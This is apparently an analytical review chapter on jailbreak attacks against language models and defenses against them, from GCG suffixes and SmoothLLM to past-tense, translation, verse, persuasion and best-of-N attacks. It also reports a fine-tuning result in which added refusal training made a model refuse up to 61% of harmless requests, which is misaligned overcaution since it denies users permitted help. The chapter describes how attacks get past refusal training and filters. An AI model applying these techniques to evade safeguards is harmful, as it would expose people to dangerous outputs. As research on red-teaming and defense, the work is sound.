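A token can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so the attacker can't simply follow the gradient. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist 256 promising replacements for each position in the suffix. It then picks 512 single-token replacements at random from the shortlists, tries each on the model, and keeps the best, repeating this process for 500 steps. To find one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over 25 requests.

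A suffix found this way worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of new requests to Llama 2, both small open models. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones. With several suffixes to try per request, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and zero without a suffix.

The same paper contains a much simpler attack. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all then worked. The suffix apparently stayed in place, so this didn't test rewording alone, but it suggested early on that plain wording mattered too.

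GCG's suffixes are easy to recognize because they are usually gibberish and sit in one block at the end of the prompt. They also break easily. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut the success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. Each defense below relies on at least one of these traits.

### Filtering by perplexity

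A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model rates as improbable text. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Because the formula averages over the prompt, a long ordinary text can hide a short strange one. For example, 180 tokens with a perplexity of 20 followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 have a combined perplexity of only about 35. A filter can avoid this by scoring short windows of text separately.

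Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on five models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' list of harmful requests. Every plainly worded request on the list therefore passed by design, and the filter only had to catch suffixes. The version without windows caught all of them on four models and 99% on the fifth, while the version with ten-token windows caught all of them on every model. The two versions also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions.

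Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, in which GCG also optimized for low perplexity. As they gave low perplexity more weight, the attack soon did no better than a request without a suffix. They called the filter promising but warned that better text optimizers might appear.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, later found that such attacks could work. They built a filter that scored text by how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens, and allowed GCG to make only replacements that passed it. Across ten models, GCG's average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. A stronger attack based on random search fell from 89% to 82%. They argued that the weak attacks in the earlier study had created "a false sense of security". The two results aren't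 directly comparable, because their filter was more lenient, letting through 99.9% of ordinary text.

The filter is weak against fluent text, whether a person or a program writes it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an automated attack that produced unreadable text, but poorly against another that produced readable text.

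### Rewriting the prompt

Paraphrasing removes a suffix instead of detecting it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt and gave the model under test only the new version. ChatGPT usually kept the request and dropped the gibberish. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Model | Request with suffix | The same, paraphrased | Request without suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
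| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing brought the first two models back to roughly the rate for plain requests. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests anyway. The small improvement there came from ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so this defense depends on the model refusing the request once the suffix is gone. (Attackers can use paraphrase too, to find a wording that the model doesn't refuse.)

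Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%. An attacker who knew the paraphrasing model could bypass the defense. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a text that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce ten adversarial tokens exactly.

A milder defense in the same study split words into unusual pieces before the model processed them. This cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggested that models learn to refuse normally tokenized requests and refuse less reliably when the pieces are unfamiliar.

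### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns a harmless one. With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2.

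Robey and colleagues also proved a guarantee. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. The defense then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

Their average attacked prompt for Llama 2 was 168 characters long, with 96 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, the defense alters 16 characters. If k = 5, at least five of the changes fall in the suffix about 99% of the time, so α is about 0.99 and the vote almost never fails. With ten copies, even α = 0.8 gives a success probability of 99.4%. But when α is low, voting makes success less likely, and α = 0.2 gives only 3.3%.

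The assumption is strict, because a real suffix may occasionally survive k changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces it with a weaker one that lets a small share ε of the altered suffixes keep working. This makes the guarantee more realistic for suffixes but doesn't extend it to other kinds of attack.

SmoothLLM did have some effect on fluent attacks. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Some of this may be a selection effect, since PAIR stops at the first prompt that works, and that prompt may fail on a second try even without a defense. Robey and colleagues' own adaptive version of GCG did no better against SmoothLLM than the ordinary version, but as with many image defenses, a failed attack by the designers is weak evidence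 that the defense is robust.

Altering characters also made the models less useful. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when 5% of the characters were altered in each of 20 copies of the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed rewriting the copies instead, for example by paraphrasing or summarizing them, and then taking the same vote. Rewriting keeps both ordinary prompts and fluent harmful ones readable.

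### Erase-and-Check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the strongest guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their defense, Erase-and-Check, runs a filter on the whole prompt to label it harmful or safe. It then deletes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each deletion. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defense rejects the prompt.

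Suppose an attacker adds a suffix s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. At some point, the defense will have deleted exactly the suffix, and the filter will receive P by itself. The defense therefore rejects P + s at least as often as the filter recognizes P:

average of D(P + s) ≥ average of F(P), whenever |s| ≤ d,

where D is 1 if the defense rejects the prompt and F is 1 if the filter alone labels it harmful. This holds for every suffix of that length, however the attacker found it, so testers can calculate the guaranteed rate without running a single attack. They only need to measure the filter on clean requests.

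Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, recognized 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests as harmful. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained on 400 of those requests and on harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, recognized all of the remaining 120. AdvBench requests are short and blunt, averaging about 16 tokens, so DistilBERT scored 100% on prompts similar to those in its training set.

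Without erasing, GCG suffixes of 12 tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero, so the protection came from the erasing. With erasing, both filters still accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts. But checking every shortened copy of a prompt becomes slow if the attacker may put tokens anywhere in it. Covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with the faster filter.

### The 2026 audit

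In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested whether these defenses help against fluent jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. Most hid the harmful request in a role-play, an invented persona or a hypothetical story, and copying such a prompt is a naive attack.

Pratap and colleagues ran six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local computer to test six defenses. Five were SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check, semantic smoothing, perplexity filtering, and self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several versions. The sixth monitors conversations and faced multi-turn attacks, so its results aren't comparable with the others'. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier, judged the answers, and three people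 checked a sample of its labels.

For each defense, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the condition it depends on and asked whether a fluent jailbreak could meet it. Before looking at any results, they predicted what the data would look like if it couldn't. They expected jailbreaks to succeed at least as often against SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing as with no defense. They expected Erase-and-Check to give the same rate however much it deleted, and the perplexity filter to detect almost nothing.

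The table gives attack success rates in percent for Gemma 4, DeepSeek-r1, OLMo-3.1, Qwen 3.6, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of other four | Mean of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 15.17 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32.0 | 62.5 | 0.4 | 16.00 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 10.66 |
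| Erase-and-Check | 20.0 | 43.0 | 4.0 | 13.16 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.0 | 52.0 | 1.6 | 11.53 |

The results broadly matched the predictions. Success rates under Erase-and-Check were the same whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Pratap and colleagues concluded that no defense consistently protected against single prompts and that some made models less safe.

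### Why the guarantees don't cover fluent prompts

Much of the audit's argument doesn't depend on experiments. The whole text of a role-play prompt conveys the request, and a few wrong letters don't change what a story means. The number of changes needed to stop the attack, k, is then larger than the number SmoothLLM makes, so α is 0 and the formula gives a defense success probability of 0. The theorem is still correct, but it is useful only against attacks that rely on a fragile suffix.

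Pratap and colleagues argue that Erase-and-Check's guarantee doesn't hold for role-play prompts because no deletion exposes a clean harmful request. Strictly, the theorem does apply to such prompts, with an empty suffix, but it then guarantees only that the defense rejects them at least as often as the filter alone would. Kumar and colleagues' 92% and 100% don't measure that rate, because they come from blunt requests of about 16 tokens, while the audit's prompts averaged roughly 400. A filter that recognized role-play jailbreaks would make the guarantee useful again, but it would catch them without the deletions.

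No theorem backs semantic smoothing or perplexity filtering. Semantic smoothing tries to preserve a prompt's meaning, which is what carries a naive attack. Self-denoised smoothing has a similar problem, because the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore it. The perplexity filter can only catch improbable text, and its designers had acknowledged that it fails on prompts written by people.

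Like the image detector that relied on the blank margins of digits, these defenses depend on a trace that a person writing a story doesn't leave. A defense can still help where its guarantee doesn't apply, as SmoothLLM appeared to do against PAIR. Only measurements can show whether it does, and the audit's measurements have several problems.

### Averages from two models

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense. Their attack success rate was already zero, so a defense could only have no effect or look harmful. Pratap and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense. Seven of these involve the four models that started at zero. For the other two, Phi-4 and Granite, the rate rose in four combinations and fell in six.

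The averages over six models therefore mostly reflect two, and they can hide opposite effects. SmoothLLM's average rise of 1.84 points combines a rise of 14 points on Phi-4, a fall of 7 on Granite and a rise of 4 on DeepSeek. The audit describes the rise on Phi-4 as its largest effect on single prompts, but self-denoised smoothing lowered Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, a change that is twice as large and has much stronger statistical support (p < 0.001). A defense that helps one model and may harm another is unreliable, but it can still be useful.

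Newer models may have been trained to refuse jailbreaks that have circulated publicly for years. If so, their refusal of all 100 prompts would be weak evidence that they would refuse new stories of the same kind.

### A filter that detected nothing

If the perplexity filter detected nothing, each model's success rate should have stayed about the same. Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11%.

A second component could explain the fall on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues report that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered out 803 records, about 27% of the total, although the main detector hadn't fired. If they counted those prompts as blocked, the defense did detect something. The configuration also lists a token-ratio detector with thresholds from 2 to 10. The original perplexity filter used a cutoff near 1,000, which nearly 90% of GCG strings exceeded in its designers' measurements. It is unclear how closely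 the audited filter matches the original.

Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%, but the filter can't have caused this, because it either stops a prompt or passes it on unchanged. The rise may come from the models' default settings, which normally add some randomness to the choice of words, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time.

The same question applies even more strongly to Erase-and-Check, which also only accepts or rejects prompts. DeepSeek's success rate nevertheless rose from 0 to 11 out of 100. If the true rate were the same in both conditions, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the runs may have differed in their settings, their judging or how the audit counted successes.

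The audit also counts 91 missed jailbreaks among records in which every erased version was "unsafe". Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one harmful version is enough to reject a prompt. If "unsafe" is the filter's verdict, the defense should have stopped all 91.

The audit's prompts included no optimized suffixes, so it didn't show that its versions of the defenses could stop the attacks they were designed for. Most of its predictions were that a defense would have no effect, and a faulty installation would produce the same result. Running a set of GCG suffixes through each defense as a control would have shown whether it was working.

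### Whether SmoothLLM harmed Phi-4

According to the audit, SmoothLLM raised the success rate of attacks on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters leave the story readable but disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal. This is plausible, because splitting words into unfamiliar pieces had also made Vicuna answer plain harmful requests more often in 2023. The rate for Phi-4 also rose under all three defenses that alter the prompt and fell under the two that only block it.

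The statistical evidence is weaker. The audit's test gives p ≈ 0.03, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the defense had no effect. But Pratap and colleagues picked this result from 30 comparisons and didn't correct for that. Even across only the ten comparisons on Phi-4 and Granite, treated as independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme is about 28%. All five comparisons on Phi-4 also use the same undefended run, so an unusually low result in that run would make several defenses look harmful at once.

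Phi-4's rate fell 13 points under the perplexity filter, almost as much as it rose under SmoothLLM. The same test, applied to 100 prompts in each condition, gives p ≈ 0.016 for the fall, slightly stronger evidence than for the rise. Unless the token-ratio heuristic caused the fall, Phi-4's rate can shift by about 13 points without a working defense.

The vote itself can also raise the rate. If Phi-4 answers a certain prompt 75% of the time, there is a 92% chance that it will answer at least six of ten unaltered copies. This effect could raise an average of 24% to at most about 30%, so it might explain some of the increase but not all of it. The judge is another possible source of error. Robey and colleagues noticed that a judge that looks for refusal phrases counted a model's confused replies to garbled prompts as jailbreaks. Llama Guard may be less prone to this.

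Noise could therefore explain the increase, especially together with the effect of voting, though it is still reasonable to suspect that SmoothLLM did harm. Pratap and colleagues treated the two runs as if they had used different prompts, although both used the same 100. Their published records would allow a paired comparison of the responses to each prompt. If SmoothLLM turned 14 refusals into answers and no answers into refusals, the odds of that by chance would be about 1 in 8,000. If it turned 29 refusals into answers and 15 answers into refusals, the evidence would be about as weak as it is now. A better test would be to send each prompt to Phi-4 many times, with one copy and with ten, and with and without the altered characters, to measure the effects of chance, voting and noise separately.

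## Rewording, translation and repetition against safety training, 2023 to 2026

With no filter in place, four of the six models in the 2026 audit of suffix filters refused every role-play jailbreak. That protection came from refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Refusal training has gaps too, and since 2023 researchers have found many of them by making changes as small as putting a request in the past tense.

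### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and abilities. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Next, people or another AI model compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict which response the judges will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model.

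For InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI looked in this last step for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(t)].

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, the model before this step. The last term rewards π for still predicting ordinary text t well, and β and γ set the weights. Only r rewards refusal, and it also rewards following instructions. Developers can't include every wording of every harmful request, so they depend on the model to refuse wordings it never saw in training.

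### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusal conflict with something else the model learned to do. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its response with an agreeable phrase. Training rewards the model for following that harmless instruction, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening. This attack worked on GPT-4 for 22% of harmful requests, but for only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!".

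Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand inputs that its safety training did not cover, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 34% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%.

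"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The responses were labeled by hand. With no attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. An attacker who could choose the best attack for each request succeeded on all 32 with both models.

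Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of either model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. But mismatched generalization can be tested, because it predicts that a new form of request should work only on models able to understand it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear.

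### Translation

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested whether translating harmful requests could get them past GPT-4's safety training. They used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, sent each version to GPT-4 once, translated the responses back and labeled them by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. These four are low-resource languages, meaning that little text in them is available for training. An attacker who could choose the best of the four for each request succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 11% for four widely used languages.

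About two-thirds of the responses in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 only identified or translated the text. This fits the prediction that an attack works only in a language in which the model can answer requests but has had little safety training. But Yong and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and some of the unclear responses may have come from bad translations.

By the time of their experiment, Base64 alone worked on only 0.19% of requests. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it, but any such protection did not extend to Zulu.

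*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested translation into Zulu on nine models, with 160 questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It succeeded on 76% of the questions with GPT-4, 49% with DeepSeek-V3 and 1% with Google's PaLM 2. The first two rates look high partly because GPT-4 answered 38% of the questions when asked in plain English, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 49%. Translation therefore doubled the rate on GPT-4 but brought no overall gain on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the comparison. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of 2026.

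### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, kept requests in English and changed only the tense, so that a question about how to do something became one about how people used to do it. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each of 100 harmful requests 20 times, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any of its 20 versions produced a harmful answer.

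Success on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge. The second figure was 65% with Llama 3 as the judge and 73% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases. A single rewording worked on 57% of requests, so repeated tries explain only part of the result. With the GPT-4 judge, success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0% to 53%. Success on OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, rose from 2% to 78%, although many of its answers were less specific.

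The future tense worked less well than the past tense, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat history as more harmless. Treating history that way would be sensible in many cases, since a question about how people once committed a crime often has an innocent purpose, but the model makes a mistake when it gives instructions that would still work today.

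They also reused GCG suffixes that other researchers had optimized on Vicuna. With the Llama 3 judge, the suffixes and the past tense each succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1% and the past tense on 65%. A developer who reused the old suffixes as a static attack set would have thought the problem was nearly solved. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, was also vulnerable to the past tense, which raised the success rate from 23% to 98% with the GPT-4 judge and from 21% to 56% with the Llama 3 judge.

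No one seems to have published a systematic retest of the past-tense attack on 2025 or 2026 models, so it is unclear whether developers have fixed the weakness.

### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as poems. They wrote 20 themselves, in English and Italian, and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. Three open models judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample. On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems and GPT-5 answered two.

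There were only 20 hand-written poems, and they had no prose versions for comparison. A larger experiment compared 1,200 standard test prompts with verse versions, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote in one pass using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 8% for the prose prompts to 43% for the poems.

The averages combine very different results for different developers. Verse raised the rate to 72% for DeepSeek's models and 66% for Google's, but only to 9% for OpenAI's and 5% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower rate on verse (0.6%) than on prose (2.3%), so "universal" in the title is too strong.

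Bisconti and colleagues also note that smaller models often resisted better, possibly because they couldn't work out what a poem was asking for. GPT-5 answered 6% of the converted poems and GPT-5 nano 1.5%. This would fit mismatched generalization, but the reverse was true of OpenAI's open models, where the 20-billion-parameter version answered 23% and the 120-billion-parameter version 9%.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of a poem matters. Verse combines meter, metaphor and unusual words, and a metaphor can hide the subject of a request as well as change its style. A 2023 attack in Wei and colleagues' study also involved poems and worked on only 12% of requests with GPT-4 and Claude, though its design may have been quite different.

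### Persuasion

Some attacks keep the request as it is and add a reason to comply. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven persuasion principles on GPT-4o mini, including appeals to authority and claims that others had already agreed. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. According to Schneier's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insult requests and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drug requests.

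The researchers ran each prompt 1,000 times and collected 28,000 responses, which implies only 28 different prompts. The rates are very precise for those prompts but provide little evidence about other wordings. An insult the user asked for is also a minor harm.

In May 2026, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) replaced this study with a larger one, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, which used 126,000 conversations with three newer reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Persuasion raised compliance with drug requests from 35.3% to 51.3%, a gain of 16 percentage points, compared with 38 for the drug request in 2025. Newer training may have reduced the effect, but the study design also changed, and an average across three companies' models can hide large differences. The newer models also complied with more than a third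 of the control prompts, so persuasion added to an existing weakness.

### Many tries at one request

An attacker can also leave the wording alone and rely on chance. Huang and colleagues' 2023 attack changes only a model's sampling settings, which control how it picks its words. Chu and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 responses per question instead of 392. It succeeded on 72% of questions with Llama 2, compared with 31% for asking once with the usual settings. The figures were 50% and 39% for Llama 3, and 44% and 39% for Llama 3.1. Meta seems to have closed most of this gap between 2023 and 2024.

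In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) changed the request slightly on every try. Their program scrambled letters, switched capitals at random and altered characters, while keeping the text readable. It sent each new version to the model until the model gave a harmful answer or the number of tries reached N. They used 159 requests and checked by hand every response their automatic judge had marked as a success.

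With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude answered only 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. With 100 tries, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests with Claude and 50% with GPT-4o, where the 100 tries cost about $9. It also succeeded on 52% of requests with a model protected by circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content.

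The random changes raised the success rate more than extra tries alone did. On three models, sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded for 24% to 68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for resending the original 500 times. But no particular change seemed to be responsible, since a successful text prompt worked again only about 30% of the time when Hughes and colleagues resent it.

They found that success grew with N roughly as

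−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b depend on the model. The two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, give b ≈ 0.28. The formula then predicts about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase therefore helps less than the one before, but the curve never levels off below 100%. For text, Hughes and colleagues used results up to 1,000 tries to predict success at 10,000 and were off by 4.4 points on average.

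Extrapolating much further is riskier. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had observed that the curve eventually changes to exponential growth, which *Escaping Alignment* finds consistent with the limited size of the datasets. A likely reason is that only a few of the 159 requests soon remain unbroken, and the chance of breaking those then determines the curve. A much larger set would usually still have some harder requests left.

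The attack has also worked on later models, including GPT-4.1-mini in the 2026 experiments of Feng and colleagues.

### Repeating one word

Repetition can also occur within a single prompt. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat one word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data.

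To confirm that the output was training data, the researchers compared it with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries, and estimated that more queries could produce over ten times as many. The model released training data 150 times as often as it did under earlier attacks, which had made it look 50 times more private than any previous model.

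Chat training had apparently taught the model to answer like an assistant without removing what it had memorized. This resembles mismatched generalization, because the protection disappeared when the model left its usual style. The prompt contains no harmful request for the model to refuse, so the attack isn't a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. It takes no skill to use, although proving that the output was real training data took a lot of work.

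Nasr and colleagues found that the attack failed on every other commercial model they tried, and gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) later reported that GPT-5 mini kept repeating the word as asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash still drifted into other text, but only after the testers used a separate technique to get past its input filter. They didn't check whether that text contained training data. The paper cites an earlier result for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which 44% of 3,750 responses drifted but only 0.35% of the tokens in those responses were copied training data. At that rate, the attack costs too much to be practical.

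### Seventeen attacks under the same conditions

These experiments used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so their success rates can't be used to rank the attacks. Chu and colleagues, however, ran 17 attacks on the same set of questions. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of them. The first column shows the average across the five open models on which they could run every attack: Vicuna, ChatGLM3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

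| Attack | Five open models | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: the plain question | 40 | 38 | 49 |
| AIM: a role-play prompt copied from a website | 41 | 62 | 100 |
| Base64 | 6 | 49 | 49 |
| Translation into Zulu | 13 | 76 | 49 |
| Changed sampling settings | 68 | – | – |
| GCG | 57 | – | – |
| PAIR: rewriting by another model | 53 | 80 | 92 |
| LAA: a handwritten template plus a suffix found by random search | 85 | 74 | 100 |

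On the open models, the optimized attacks clearly did better than copying, encoding or translating a prompt, but changing the sampling settings beat GCG. On each of the two more capable models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, at least one simple attack matched an optimized one. Translating into Zulu did about as well as PAIR and LAA on GPT-4, and the copied role-play matched LAA on DeepSeek-V3.

The published averages can mislead because they cover different models. AIM's 62% covers nine models, while GCG's 57% covers only the five open ones, where AIM reached 41%. AIM, Base64 and Zulu also had only one prompt and one response per question, while PAIR could rewrite a question up to 50 times and GCG took 500 steps. An attacker who tried all three simple methods would succeed more often than the figure for any one of them suggests.

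An earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also measured running time. GCG took an average of 2,162 minutes for the 160 questions, more than six times as long as changing the sampling settings. Encoding a question or pasting it into a copied prompt took almost no time.

The high rates for plain questions come largely from topics such as politics or impersonation, which company policies restrict but models usually discuss. Models answered only 3% of the plain questions about illegal activities, and the attacks raised that to 42% on average. On Llama 3 and 3.1, by contrast, the AIM prompt succeeded on none of the 160 questions, even those the models answered when asked plainly. The models had apparently learned to reject the prompt, whatever question it contained.

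Chu and colleagues then applied eight outside defenses at once. Averaged over the models each attack could run on, the success rates of AIM and LAA fell to zero, PAIR's fell from 64% to 16%, and Zulu's fell from 30% to 4%. A perplexity filter alone was enough to produce the drop for Zulu, so translation, though naive, is an attack that such a filter can detect. A filter that rejects Zulu would presumably also block people who write in it for ordinary reasons.

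### Repairing the cause or only the form

In the past-tense study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion directly tested what happens when developers add a missing form to training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. All figures in the table are percentages, and GPT-4 judged the attacks.

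| Refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The added training also worked on requests that weren't in its data, so the model hadn't just memorized forbidden questions. But the model also refused many more harmless requests, and some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the balance. They didn't report whether the training helped against requests disguised in other ways, such as by translation.

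Evidence from commercial models suggests that resistance to one kind of attack often doesn't protect against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless question placed inside the role-play, yet at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. GPT-4o resisted old adversarial suffixes but had little protection against requests reworded in the past tense.

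Attackers can also combine techniques, which makes it harder to fix weaknesses one at a time. On Claude v1.3, requiring an agreeable opening never worked alone, forbidding common refusal phrases worked on 16% of requests, and encoding the request in Base64 worked on 38%. An attacker trying each method separately could have succeeded on at most 54% of requests, even if the last two had worked on entirely different ones. Using all three in one prompt worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination lies outside the model's safety training.

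The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* goes further, arguing that safety training teaches a model to refuse familiar inputs without teaching it the rule its developers intended. That would explain why repairs stay so narrow. However, refusal carries over to many new inputs. GPT-4 rejected 96% of AdvBench requests in Ukrainian and 99% in Italian, and a model that had learned only to recognize particular English wordings would have done much worse.

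The verse results don't rule out a broader fix. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused most harmful requests written as poems, while Google's and DeepSeek's answered most of them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on such poems. If they hadn't, their methods must have taught the models something more general than the form of a request.

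## Whether simple attacks produce usable answers and who uses them, 2024 to 2026

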